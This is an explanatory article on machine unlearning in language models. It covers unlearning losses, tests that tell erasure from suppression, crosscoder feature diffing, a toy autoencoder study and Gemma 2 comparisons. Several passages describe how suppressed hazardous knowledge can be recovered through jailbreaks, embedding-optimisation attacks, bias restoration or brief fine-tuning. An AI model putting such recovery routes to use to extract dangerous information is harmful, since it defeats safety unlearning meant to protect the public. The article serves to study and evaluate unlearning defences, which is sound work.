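# Comparing a model's features before and after unlearning to tell erasure from suppression

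## Erasing a concept, suppressing it, and comparing features before and after

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as though part of its training data had never been there. The data may be a person's private details, a copyrighted novel, or information about making pathogens. Retraining from scratch without the data would achieve this, but it costs far too much for a large language model, so developers instead train the existing model a little further with an objective designed to remove the data's influence. The demand comes partly from privacy law, since the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask for the deletion of their data, and partly from safety, since no prompt can extract instructions for culturing a dangerous virus from a model that doesn't contain that information.

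This further training changes what the model outputs, but it may not change what the model has stored. A model that no longer answers questions about a virus may have lost the facts, or it may still store them while something blocks them from the output. In the second case, a well-chosen prompt or a short period of fine-tuning could bring them back. Since the model fails to answer in both cases, one way to find out more is to break its internal activity into interpretable parts, called features, before and after unlearning, and see which features are gone. How much this comparison can establish depends on what exactly the training optimised, what counts as "gone", and where in the network one looks.

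### What unlearning and refusal training optimise

Every unlearning method starts from a concept, meaning the subject matter, class or body of facts that the model should forget. A *forget set* holds the data whose influence should be removed, and a *retain set* holds the data on which behaviour should stay the same. The unlearned model is usually compared with a *retrained reference*, a model trained only on the retain set. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, defines the task as bringing the model's output distribution as close as possible to that of the retrained reference. Most of the losses that people use in practice are also about outputs.

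Gradient ascent is the simplest of these. Ordinary training lowers the model's error in predicting the next word, and gradient ascent raises that error on the forget set; Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, proposed doing this by just flipping the sign of the original objective. If $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to text $y$ after prompt $x$, training minimises

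$$L_{\text{GA}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

This loss has no lower bound, because the logarithm of the probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training therefore keeps lowering the probability long after the model has stopped producing the text. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that the model's general usefulness soon collapses and its answers turn to gibberish.

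Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is their repair. Preference optimisation trains a model to favour one answer over another, and NPO keeps only the disfavoured answers, which here are the forget set:

$$L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1+\Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning. The loss cannot drop below zero. Its gradient is the gradient ascent update multiplied by a weight that shrinks as the text becomes less likely, and $\beta$ controls how soon the weight shrinks. With $\beta=1$, the weight is 1 at the start and about 0.02 once the probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value.

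Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced for hazardous knowledge, leaves the output alone and works on activations, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. In the form that Ren and colleagues give, with $h(x)$ for the activations at a chosen layer,

$$L_{\text{RMU}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big\|h_\theta(x)-c\,u\big\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big\|h_\theta(x)-h_{\text{ref}}(x)\big\|^2 .$$

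The vector $u$ is random and fixed, $c$ sets its length, and $\alpha$ balances the two terms. The first term moves activations on forget-set text towards one arbitrary point, and the second keeps activations on all other text close to their original values.

Refusal training only teaches the model to answer certain requests with a refusal or an "I don't know", without trying to change what it knows. Ren and colleagues classify refusal training and RMU as methods intended to suppress knowledge, and gradient ascent and NPO as methods intended to remove it. They question whether the second group actually removes knowledge, since no theory guarantees that gradient ascent removes anything. The loss functions support this doubt because they depend only on output probabilities or on the activations at one layer, not on what the weights store. A model that hides the forget set perfectly therefore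 reaches the same loss as a model that has lost it.

### Erasure and suppression

*Erasure* means the stored information is gone, so no readout can recover it and a short training run teaches it no faster than it would to a model that never had it. *Suppression* means the model still stores the information but no longer shows it in the output. *Gating* is suppression in which a mechanism blocks a feature, or its effect on the output, only on certain inputs.

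*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) uses a thought experiment to define erasure more strictly. One model is trained in our world, where the World Health Organization dates from 1948, and another in a world where it dates from 1949. Both then unlearn the founding year. If the method erases the fact, the two models' final weights should not differ in any predictable way. Formally, erasure requires zero mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer, $I(U(\theta);Y)=0$, where $\theta$ is the weights after training, $U$ is the unlearning procedure and $Y$ is the answer. The definition covers only facts that can't be guessed, because a model that knows some twentieth-century history can rule out most dates without having stored the right one.

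Nobody can compute that quantity for a real language model. What researchers have instead are tests, and most of them are one-sided.

A *relearning test* briefly trains the unlearned model further, then measures its recovery of forgotten items that were not in the training data. Deeb and Roger split the forgotten facts into two groups, chosen so that knowing one group doesn't help a model infer the other. They train on one group and test on the other, so any recovery must come from what the model already held. A failure to recover is weaker evidence, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, undoing the hiding for some facts would not restore the rest.

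A *probe* is a separate predictor that researchers train to read information from a model's activations. A probe may fail because of its own limits, even if the information remains. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026), a study of a very small network, reports residual information that a linear probe misses and a more flexible one detects. A probe also reads only activations, not weights. Deeb and Roger point out that probes on RMU models have poor accuracy, although jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) still extract the knowledge.

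A *restoration test* sets chosen internal values back towards their earlier state and checks whether the forgotten behaviour returns. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, do this with image classifiers. They restore the features of the forgotten class to their values in the original model, and treat a rise in accuracy on that class as a sign of suppression. A recovery needs careful interpretation. Samanta and colleagues insist on trying the same intervention on inputs that lack the target, because a change that raises the output on every input has not recovered the ability to detect the target. And when the restored values come from the original model, a recovery shows that the later layers can still use the feature, but not whether the unlearned model can still compute it.

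Tests can also seem to find knowledge that a model never had. Ren and colleagues describe attacks that optimise the numerical embedding of a prompt, which is far more flexible than words, until the model produces the forgotten text. Later work found that the same attack extracts text the model has never seen, because the optimisation writes the text into the input. The definition of erasure therefore includes a comparison with a model that never had the information, since a powerful enough readout would otherwise seem to find it in every model.

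How much the distinction matters depends on the purpose. Deletion under privacy law may call for real removal, but Ren and colleagues suggest that suppression may be enough for filtering harmful answers. Deeb and Roger accept that safety might only require making information hard enough to reach, but they reply that "hard enough" is difficult to measure and that people have overestimated how well models resist jailbreaks. Suppression also offers little protection once the weights are public, since anyone with them can fine-tune the model.

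### Recognition, facts and disposition

Saying that a model "knows about" a virus can mean that it recognises text about the virus, stores facts about it, or is disposed to state those facts when asked. Training can remove these abilities separately. Refusal training targets the disposition to state the facts, but it depends on recognition, because a model that cannot tell a virology question from a cookery question cannot refuse only the virology question.

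There is good evidence that a model can still recognize material after unlearning it. In the TOFU benchmark, a model first learns the biographies of 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment that compared the model's internal representations of questions about forgotten authors, retained authors, and invented authors it had never seen. All the questions come from the same synthetic distribution, so their representations start out similar. After unlearning, the representations of questions about retained and never-seen authors were still close together, but those of questions about forgotten authors had moved far away. If the model had really lost the forgotten authors, it should represent questions about them much like questions about never-seen authors. Putting a question about a forgotten author next to an ordinary question also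 made the model worse at the ordinary question, which fits the idea that forgotten material now triggers the model to act ignorant.

That experiment gives little evidence about whether the facts survived. The same survey cites another observation on TOFU, in which a model unlearned by gradient ascent made up an answer to the full question but gave the correct answer when the prompt contained only a fragment of the question. In that case, the model still contained the fact but no longer tended to state it in reply to one particular wording.

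The distinction seriously complicates a comparison of features. A feature that responds to text about the virus shows that the model recognizes the topic, but the model may need only the words in the input to do that. A model that never learned a single fact about the virus could have the same feature. Showing that a feature carries a stored fact requires more evidence. For example, the feature's value might differ depending on whether the true answer is 1948 or 1949, or changing its value might move the model from a wrong answer to the right one.

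### Features, dictionaries and crosscoders

A *feature* is a direction or pattern in a model's activations that responds to something identifiable in the input. The activations at one layer form a long vector, and much interpretability research assumes that each concept corresponds to a direction in that vector space, with the distance along the direction giving the concept's strength. Models appear to represent more features than the space has dimensions, which is possible because the directions need not be at right angles. This is called *superposition*. Overlapping features interfere, but the interference is tolerable as long as only a few are active at a time. Superposition makes single neurons hard to interpret, because most features are spread over many neurons, and removing one direction can damage features that overlap with it.

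A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network trained to separate overlapping features. It learns a *dictionary*, a long list of features. Each entry, called a *latent*, has a fixed decoder vector $d_i$ and an activation value $f_i(x)$, which is zero on most inputs. The SAE reconstructs a model's activation vector as $\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$ plus a constant, and is trained to do this accurately with few active latents. A latent is only an estimate of a feature. Dictionaries can miss features, merge several into one latent, or split one across several.

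*Feature-level diffing* compares two versions of a model to see which features training has added, removed, weakened or kept. To save compute, one can train a single SAE on the original model and apply it to both versions. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) reports that an SAE often transfers well from a base model to its fine-tuned version, but has no entries for features that exist only in the new model. If each model has its own set of features, one has to pair them up afterwards. *Suppression or Deletion* does this with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best one-to-one matching.

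The *crosscoder*, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced at the AI company Anthropic, avoids the pairing problem by training one sparse autoencoder on both models at once. Feed the same text $x$ to the model before and after unlearning, and call the activations at the chosen layer $h^{\text{bef}}(x)$ and $h^{\text{aft}}(x)$. A shared encoder turns the pair into one set of latent activations:

$$f(x)=\text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{bef}}\,h^{\text{bef}}(x)+W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{aft}}\,h^{\text{aft}}(x)+b_{\text{enc}}\big),$$

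where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Two decoders then rebuild the two models' activations from that one set:

$$\hat h^{\text{bef}}(x)=\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i^{\text{bef}}+b^{\text{bef}},\qquad \hat h^{\text{aft}}(x)=\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i^{\text{aft}}+b^{\text{aft}}.$$

The loss adds the two reconstruction errors to a penalty on active latents, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty:

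$$L=\big\|h^{\text{bef}}-\hat h^{\text{bef}}\big\|^2+\big\|h^{\text{aft}}-\hat h^{\text{aft}}\big\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\Big(\big\|d_i^{\text{bef}}\big\|+\big\|d_i^{\text{aft}}\big\|\Big).$$

Since both reconstructions use the same $f_i(x)$, any difference between the models has to appear in the decoder vectors. If a feature helps to rebuild the old model's activations and is of no use for the new model's, the penalty shortens $d_i^{\text{aft}}$ towards zero. The *relative decoder norm* puts this in one number. In the form used by Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, and here with the unlearned model on top, it is

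$$R_i=\frac{\|d_i^{\text{aft}}\|}{\|d_i^{\text{bef}}\|+\|d_i^{\text{aft}}\|}.$$

If a latent's decoder vector has length 1.0 in both models, $R_i$ is 0.5 and the models share the latent. If the length is 1.0 before unlearning and 0.05 after, $R_i$ is about 0.05 and the latent belongs almost entirely to the old model. If those lengths are swapped, $R_i$ is about 0.95, which suggests that the latent represents something unlearning added.

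Measured values can fall short of 0 and 1. Jiralerspong and Bricken used a standard crosscoder to compare two chat models of different architecture, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The 500 latents that leaned furthest towards each model averaged 0.89 at one end of the scale and 0.17 at the other. Even the most extreme latents kept some connection to both models, which Jiralerspong and Bricken attribute to a bias in the loss towards latents that help with both reconstructions. Cut-offs do not carry over between papers, because the formulas differ. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use a formula that agrees with this one at 0, 0.5 and 1 but gives 0.25 for lengths of 1.0 and 0.5, where $R_i$ is 0.33. They also show that the sparsity penalty can make a latent look exclusive to one model when both have it.

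In the original demonstration, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents' relative norms fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand latents exclusive to each model and nearly all the others shared. Most of the exclusive latents had no obvious meaning. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues later found, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, that exclusive latents tend to respond to several unrelated things and to be active on many inputs. This complicates the study of unlearning, because a lost concept should appear among these exclusive latents.

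The relative norm $R_i$ is a kind of average over the text on which the crosscoder trained. If a feature keeps its full strength on half of the inputs where it used to fire and disappears on the other half, the best-fitting $d_i^{\text{aft}}$, ignoring the penalty, is half its old length, because one shared activation has to serve both models. $R_i$ is then 0.33, the same as for a feature at half strength on every input. If a gate closes only on forget-set prompts, and those are a tiny fraction of the training text, $R_i$ will barely move from 0.5.

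The other property is that the encoder adds up contributions from both models, so a latent can fire on a forget-set prompt because of the old model's activations alone. Its firing therefore doesn't prove that the unlearned model still has the feature. Checking that requires examining the unlearned model by itself.

### What a comparison at one layer can show

Most comparisons cover a single layer. The table shows what an ideal crosscoder, free of the biases above, would learn at that layer in five situations. It assumes that the old model had a clear latent for the concept there and that the crosscoder's training text contained plenty of forget-set material.

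| What happened to the concept | The concept's latent at the compared layer | Relative decoder norm | Does the model still store the knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Erasure | Missing from the unlearned model | Near 0 | No |
| (b) A block after the compared layer | Present, with its old strength and direction | Near 0.5 | Yes |
| (c) A block before the compared layer | Missing, or weak if the block acts only on some inputs | Near 0, or somewhere between 0 and 0.5 | Yes |
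| (d) An added signal that covers it | Present, with a new latent active on the same inputs | Near 0.5 for the concept, near 1 for the added signal | Yes |
| (e) A move to another direction or layer | Present with a changed direction, or missing | Near 0.5 with poorly aligned decoder vectors, or near 0 | Yes |

The same blocking mechanism can come after one layer we compare and before another. Suppose unlearning installs a gate at layer 12 that blocks a concept. Comparing features from before and after unlearning would show the concept intact at layer 8 but missing at layer 16. Someone who looked only at layer 16 could mistakenly conclude that the concept had been erased.

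A moved feature is harder to detect because a crosscoder identifies a feature by the inputs on which it fires and lets its direction differ between the models. If the feature still fires on the same texts but points in a different direction, the latent stays shared, and only the angle between its two decoder vectors shows the change. Lindsey and colleagues saw something like this in Claude 3 Sonnet. Almost all shared latents had closely aligned decoder vectors, but for a few thousand the alignment was very low or even negative. They suspect, without having looked into it closely, that the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way. If the feature also fires on different inputs than before, the crosscoder may record one latent that only the old model has and another that only the new model has, and the first can't be distinguished from a lost feature. If the feature has moved to a different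 layer, a comparison at the original layer won't show the move.

Erasure leaves none of the forgotten knowledge in the model, so a single feature that still carries it after unlearning is enough to disprove erasure. A missing feature gives little reason to prefer erasure over other explanations, because it would be about as likely if something upstream blocked the feature or if the knowledge had moved elsewhere in the model.

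The positive half of this argument holds only if the feature really "carries the knowledge". A latent with a relative norm of 0.5 that responds to virology text may show only that the model recognizes the topic. A refusal-trained model would need such a latent, and so might a model that had really lost every fact about viruses. The feature refutes a claim of erasure when it can be read from the unlearned model alone and distinguishes right answers from wrong ones in a way that a retrained reference model cannot match.

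Comparing features at every layer helps with the negative half, because it would expose a gate like the one at layer 12 and find a feature that had only moved to another layer. But it would still miss knowledge that is stored in the weights and never becomes active. If a model normally recalls a fact at layer 20 in response to a cue from layer 10, and unlearning blocks the cue, the fact appears in no layer's activations and the comparison would not find it. Restoring the cue might bring the fact back, and so might a little further training.

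## A small autoencoder in which every feature is known

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against. Samanta and colleagues avoid this problem by using a network so small that they can choose the features themselves. They train it to stop outputting one feature. Because they know exactly how that feature enters and leaves the network, they can measure what the training did to it.

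### The network and its suppression loss

The network is an autoencoder, which compresses an input and then tries to rebuild it. The input is a list of 16 numbers, one per feature. Each feature has a 10% chance of being present, with a random value between 0.2 and 1, and its number is otherwise zero. With $x$ for the input and $h$ for the four hidden values,

$$h=Ex,\qquad \hat x=\text{ReLU}(Uh+b).$$

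Feature $i$ enters the hidden layer along column $e_i$ of the encoder $E$. The network reads it out with row $u_i$ of $U$, adds a bias $b_i$, and applies ReLU.

The autoencoder represents sixteen features in four dimensions. Samanta and colleagues placed two of them, A and B, on the same axis in opposite directions, so $e_A=-e_B$, each with length 0.2. From A and B, the hidden layer receives only the difference, $e_B(x_B-x_A)$. Networks sometimes learn this arrangement on their own. In 1,200 further runs with a freely trained encoder, A and B ended up nearly opposite in 13 of 240 networks when they occurred independently, and in 116 of 240 when they never occurred together.

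B is the feature to forget. Deleting its direction from the hidden layer would delete A as well, and when Samanta and colleagues tried this, the error on A more than doubled. The output layer can do better, because ReLU can silence B and leave A alone. The suppression loss is

$$L=\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{16}\sum_{i}(\hat x_i-x_i)^2+\hat x_B^2\Big].$$

The sum still includes B, so the loss rewards the network for outputting B's correct value and, 16 times as strongly, for outputting zero. The loss is lowest when the output is $x_B/17$. A network could produce this by dividing an accurate B output by 17, which would leave B exactly as easy to detect as before, so the loss doesn't require the network to lose any information about B. But training usually missed this solution and pushed B's output to zero on almost every input.

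### Restoring one bias

In the first experiment the encoder stays fixed, so only the readout can learn to suppress B. Samanta and colleagues score detection by AUROC, the probability that a random input containing B gets a higher B output than a random input without it, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5. After suppression, 100 networks averaged 0.505. Restoring only B's bias to its value before suppression raised the average to 0.815. At a threshold that gives about 1% false alarms, the repaired networks detected 35.5% of the inputs containing B. In a separate set of 30 networks, AUROC was 0.853 before suppression and 0.820 after the repair, so the change in B's bias accounted for most of the loss.

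An input containing only B, with value $m$, gives the score $q_Bm+b_B$ before ReLU, where $q_B=u_B^\top e_B$. In all 100 networks $q_B$ was still positive after suppression, so more B still produced a higher score, but the bias kept that score below zero. With made-up values of $q_B=0.5$ and $b_B=-0.6$, a full-strength B ($m=1$) scores $-0.1$, which ReLU turns into zero. If the bias is put back to $-0.05$, the same input scores $0.45$ and B is visible again.

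Taking the hidden score's absolute value instead of applying ReLU is a simpler way to expose it and makes the B output larger, but AUROC falls to 0.159, far below chance. A pushes the score in the opposite direction from B. With the made-up numbers, an input containing only a full-strength A scores $-1.1$, which has an absolute value of 1.1, compared with 0.1 for B. The patched network's B output is therefore largest when only A is present. When Samanta and colleagues compared inputs containing only A with inputs containing only B, all 100 patched networks ranked every pair in the wrong order.

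The two repairs look equally good on inputs that contain B, where the mean squared error is 0.223 with the bias restored and 0.229 with the absolute value. On inputs without B, the errors are 0.0014 and 0.912, and the absolute-value patch gives an average B output of 0.766 even when the input is empty. A restoration test that counts only how often the forgotten answer comes back would miss this difference, which is why the control on target-absent inputs is needed.

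Restoring a bias moves all the scores up or down together without changing their order, so it can only uncover a ranking that already exists. It also can't separate inputs that the hidden layer has merged. For example, an input with A at 0.3 contributes the same thing to the hidden layer as an input with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3, so no readout can get B right for both.

The fixed encoder also limits what the experiment can show about forgetting, because the hidden layer could not have lost B. The networks with the imposed A–B axis never trained their encoder, so a network that had never learned to report B would have the same hidden layer, and a probe there would find B equally well. These networks stored what they had learned about B in the readout row and the bias. The success of the repair is informative because it shows that much of the learned row survived suppression.

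Results differed in other versions of the network. With a second, trainable layer between the fixed encoder and the output, restoring the bias raised AUROC only from 0.509 to 0.538. Restoring B's whole readout row as well raised it to 0.688, compared with 0.787 before suppression. In a third design, Samanta and colleagues replaced ReLU at the output with GELU, a smooth function that does not cut off negative scores. Suppression then shrank B's typical output from 0.136 to 0.007, but AUROC stayed at 0.851, so the nearly zero output still ranked inputs almost as well as before.

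### When the encoder can change

Most unlearning methods for language models change the layers that build the representation as well as the last readout. When Samanta and colleagues let the encoder train at the same rate as the rest of the network, the length of $e_B$ fell from 0.2000 to 0.0023. B was then gone by two tests: restoring the bias no longer brought it back (AUROC 0.501), and the score of a linear probe trained on the hidden layer fell from 0.867 to 0.511.

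Gradient-boosted decision trees, a more flexible probe that combines many small yes-or-no splits of the data, still detected B after suppression, with an AUROC of 0.722, down from 0.931 before. Samanta and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, although they fixed the probe's settings before looking at its test scores. They then added random noise to the hidden values, at 10% of those values' typical size before suppression. The noise lowered the trees' AUROC after suppression to 0.502, but lowered their AUROC before suppression only slightly, to 0.915.

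The trees may be able to do this because the inputs are sparse. In about a fifth of them, none of the other 15 features is present, so the hidden values are exactly zero if B is absent and very slightly different from zero if B is present. A decision tree can split on that difference however small it is. By a rough calculation, a probe that could recognise only these cases would score about 0.69, not far below the measured 0.722. If this explanation is right, noise should destroy the signal, and it did.

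It is harder to decide whether such a trace counts as retained knowledge. It rules out erasure if erasure means that no readout can recover the information. But the information here is whether B is in the current input, and any encoder that doesn't set $e_B$ to exactly zero will pass some of it on, including a random, untrained encoder. Comparing these networks with ones that never learned to report B would help settle this, as would a relearning test, but Samanta and colleagues did neither. Their results do establish that a failed linear probe and a failed bias repair together are not enough to conclude that B is gone.

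### Why training the other outputs weakens B

The collapse of $e_B$ came mostly from training the other outputs on inputs that contained B, rather than from the penalty on B's output. Samanta and colleagues took 30 networks that had already suppressed B with a fixed encoder, unfroze the encoder, and trained each network in three separate runs of 5,000 steps. Training only the other 15 outputs, with no loss on B's output, shrank $e_B$ to 0.0025. The same training with B always absent from the inputs left $e_B$ at 0.2000. Training only B's output, with the penalty included, left it at 0.1756.

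The accompanying theorem explains this as interference. Let $r$ be the 15 other features, $v$ the direction $e_B$, and $\xi$ the value of B minus its mean. Suppose the network's predictions for the other features have the form

$$\hat r=f_0(r)+C(r)\,v\,\xi,$$

where $f_0(r)$ is the prediction without the variation in B and $C(r)$ describes how a push along $v$ disturbs the outputs. Squaring the error produces a cross term proportional to $\xi$. Because B is independent of the other features and $\xi$ has mean zero, that term averages out, leaving

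$$L_R(v)=L_R(0)+\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n}\,v^\top Hv,\qquad H=\mathbb{E}\big[C(r)^\top C(r)\big],$$

with $\sigma_B^2$ for the variance of B and $n=16$. The added term is never negative. B tells the network nothing about the other features, so any effect that it has on their outputs is noise, and the network lowers its error by shrinking $v$. If $f_0$ and $C$ stay fixed, gradient descent with very small steps gives

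$$v(t)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{2\sigma_B^2}{n}Ht\Big)\,v(0).$$

The parts of $v$ that affect the other outputs decay exponentially, and any part that doesn't affect them stays unchanged. With fifteen other outputs reading only four dimensions, every part of $v$ probably affects at least one of them and so decays. B survives ordinary training because its own output requires it, and suppression removes that requirement.

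The theorem describes a simplified case, since in the real network everything trains at once and B can change which outputs ReLU cuts off. The condition that B is independent of the other features is stronger. If B helped to predict some of them, keeping part of B would lower their losses, so training would favor keeping it. Facts about a virus presumably help to predict other text about biology, which is one reason to doubt that ordinary training would remove them so thoroughly.

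The result for inputs without B may matter more in practice. Retain sets for unlearning generally leave out the forgotten material, so they resemble the condition in which $e_B$ stayed at its full length. If the analogy holds, training on a retain set does little to remove the forgotten concept's representation, because the concept never appears in the set and so causes no interference.

### What a comparison of hidden features would show

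Samanta and colleagues did not train a crosscoder on these networks, so what follows is an inference from their measurements. Suppose an ideal crosscoder learned one latent for B, with decoder vectors equal to $e_B$ before and after training. The lengths of those two vectors then determine the relative decoder norm $R_i$. The table lists $R_i$ alongside the AUROC of their probes, which were trained on the hidden layer.

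| Training | Length of $e_B$ afterwards | Implied $R_i$ | Linear probe | Tree probe | Tree probe with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression, encoder fixed | 0.2000 | 0.50 | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.915 |
| Suppression, encoder trained | 0.0023 | 0.01 | 0.511 | 0.722 | 0.502 |
| Other outputs only, B in the inputs | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.508 | 0.718 | 0.506 |
| Other outputs only, B never in the inputs | 0.2000 | 0.50 | 0.702 | 0.927 | 0.915 |
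| B's output only | 0.1756 | 0.47 | 0.882 | 0.944 | 0.923 |

Because the encoder is fixed, the hidden layers before and after suppression are identical, and the crosscoder would correctly classify every latent as shared. Only a comparison of the outputs would show that the network no longer outputs B.

With the encoder trained, an $R_i$ of 0.01 would class B as a feature that only the old network has. This accurately reflects B's strength, since about 1% of it remains, but it isn't evidence of erasure, because the trees still detect B. A real crosscoder's sparsity penalty would probably reduce that 1% to zero. As a remedy, Minder and colleagues propose directly measuring how well the latent explains each model's activations, but for B this would also give a value near 0.01.

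The fourth row shows a different weakness of using norms. B's vector keeps its full length and $R_i$ stays at 0.5, but the linear probe's score falls from 0.867 to 0.702. The vectors of the other features moved during training, which made B harder to separate from them. Norms don't measure this change because each one describes a single feature.

All of this assumes that the crosscoder learns a latent for B, which is doubtful when features have opposite directions. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a sparse autoencoder on a similar toy network that packs 32 features into eight dimensions. Each of the 22 features that the network represented well had a closely matching decoder vector, ignoring sign. But two of the matched latents never fired in 500 samples containing their feature. Both features pointed opposite to another feature, and the autoencoder had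 learned a single latent for each pair, which fired only for the other feature. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes a related theoretical argument that features which share dimensions with many others are too weak in the dictionary or missing from it.

If a crosscoder treated A and B this way, it might have one latent for their axis, firing for A. That latent would stay shared as long as A kept its strength, so B could lose 99% of its strength without any visible change in the comparison. This error is the opposite of the earlier one, in which the crosscoder overstated a loss.

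### Features that fade or lose their readout across tasks

Catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old task while learning a new one, has the same two possible outcomes without anyone intending them. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe it in terms of each feature's vector $\phi_i$ and its *allocated capacity*,

$$C_i=\frac{(\phi_i^\top\phi_i)^2}{\sum_j(\phi_i^\top\phi_j)^2},$$

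which is 1 when the feature has a direction to itself and falls as it shares that direction with others. A feature can lose capacity by rotating towards its neighbours (*overlap*) or by shrinking while it overlaps with them (*fading*). It can also keep its capacity while the later layers stop reading it correctly, which Masip and colleagues call *readout misalignment*. In these terms, Samanta and colleagues' fixed-encoder networks have a readout problem, and their trained encoders make B fade.

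The two papers also agree on the cause. Masip and colleagues study a linear model with a readout vector $w$ for the new task, and find that the average update to a feature is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi_i]=-\eta\Big(\sum_j\gamma_j\,\mathbb{E}[f_if_j]-\beta_i\Big)w,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $f_i$ the feature's activation, $\gamma_j=w^\top\phi_j$ the readout's reliance on feature $j$, and $\beta_i$ how well feature $i$ predicts the new task's labels. A feature that never fires during the new task gets no update, just as $e_B$ did not move when B was absent. A feature that fires without being useful gets pushed around and has nothing to hold it in place. In their simulations with fully shared features, forgetting was worst for such uninformative features, at 0.36 on a scale where 1 is total loss. It was 0.33 when the two tasks used the features in opposite ways and 0.21 when they used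 them in the same way. The protection for absent features does depend on the optimiser, because weight decay, a common setting that steadily shrinks all weights, makes unused features fade too. Samanta and colleagues trained without it.

Masip and colleagues then apply a crosscoder to a small but real network, a vision transformer that learned the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 image set two at a time, with a separate output head for each pair. They trained the crosscoder on all five stages together and followed the five most important features of each task. As accuracy on old tasks dropped, the decoder vectors of those tasks' features got shorter, but their overlap changed little. To test for readout misalignment, they built a new output head from the features' current decoder vectors, which should restore accuracy if the features are intact and only the readout is out of date. The new head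 restored accuracy on the first task but barely improved it on the others. They conclude that fading was the main cause of the lost accuracy.

That conclusion is weaker than it may look, because a head built from five estimated features can fail if the crosscoder estimated them badly or if the information now lies elsewhere. The tree probe exposed the same problem in the smaller network. The data from Masip and colleagues contain a possible example of information lying elsewhere. One feature that mattered for the first task had faded in the last layer by the fifth task, while a feature that seems to represent the same thing, a flat surface such as a floor, was important in a middle layer. The two earlier layers they examined gained capacity during training. When the network used one shared output head for all ten classes, overlap grew more and the vectors shrank less. They call the study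 preliminary and have not tested how much the results depend on the particular crosscoder.

### From the toy model to larger networks

Samanta and colleagues do not claim that language models forget in the same way. The features in their experiment are independent and synthetic, and the bias repair needs a saved copy of the old bias, which an attacker would not normally have. The network also stores no facts, since it only detects whether B is in its input.

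The closest Samanta and colleagues come to testing a language model is a tiny transformer with a vocabulary of 32 tokens, trained to avoid one token. Raising that token's output bias increased its average probability from 0.0031 to 0.0035. They do not count this as recovery, because raising a token's bias always raises its probability, whatever information the network retains. Evidence from larger networks has to come from other interventions, such as restoring the sparse features of an image classifier, as in *Suppression or Deletion*, or finding the neurons in a language model that suppress an unlearned answer.

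## Gemma 2 before and after chat and refusal training

Refusal training doesn't try to remove knowledge, so comparing a language model's features before and after it should show that the features for dangerous subjects remain and that something new leads to a refusal. If the comparison showed large losses of those features instead, that would be a reason to distrust the comparison method. Refusal training is therefore a good way to check the method before using it on models that have supposedly forgotten something.

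The best-studied comparison of this kind uses Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google that comes in two versions. The base version only continues text. The chat version was trained further to hold a conversation, follow instructions and decline some requests. Refusal is one of many changes, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

### Two ways for a shared feature to look exclusive

In their 2024 comparison of Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, Lindsey and colleagues found most of the exclusive latents hard to interpret, but a few made sense. Some of these, found only in the base model, represented the kinds of exchanges between a human and an assistant that Anthropic trains Claude to avoid. The others are hard to interpret either because fine-tuning makes changes that are hard to describe or because many of them aren't really exclusive.

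Minder and colleagues found good evidence that many latents that look chat-only represent features the base model also has. They trained a crosscoder with 73,728 latents on layer 13 of Gemma's 26 layers, using web text and chat logs. They classified latents with a relative decoder norm above 0.9 as chat-only, below 0.1 as base-only, and between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared. This gave 3,176 chat-only latents. But the crosscoder's sparsity penalty can make a latent look chat-only in two ways even when both models have the feature.

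One is *complete shrinkage*. The penalty grows with the length of the decoder vectors, so the crosscoder drops a feature from a model's reconstruction when including it would add more to the penalty than it takes off the reconstruction error. As a simplified example, suppose a feature contributes a vector of length $a$ to a model's activations, and no other latent helps to reconstruct it. Under the crosscoder loss given earlier, the best reconstruction has length $a-\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda=1$, a feature of length 1.0 in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model gets reconstructions of length 0.5 and 0. The latent looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has the feature at half strength.

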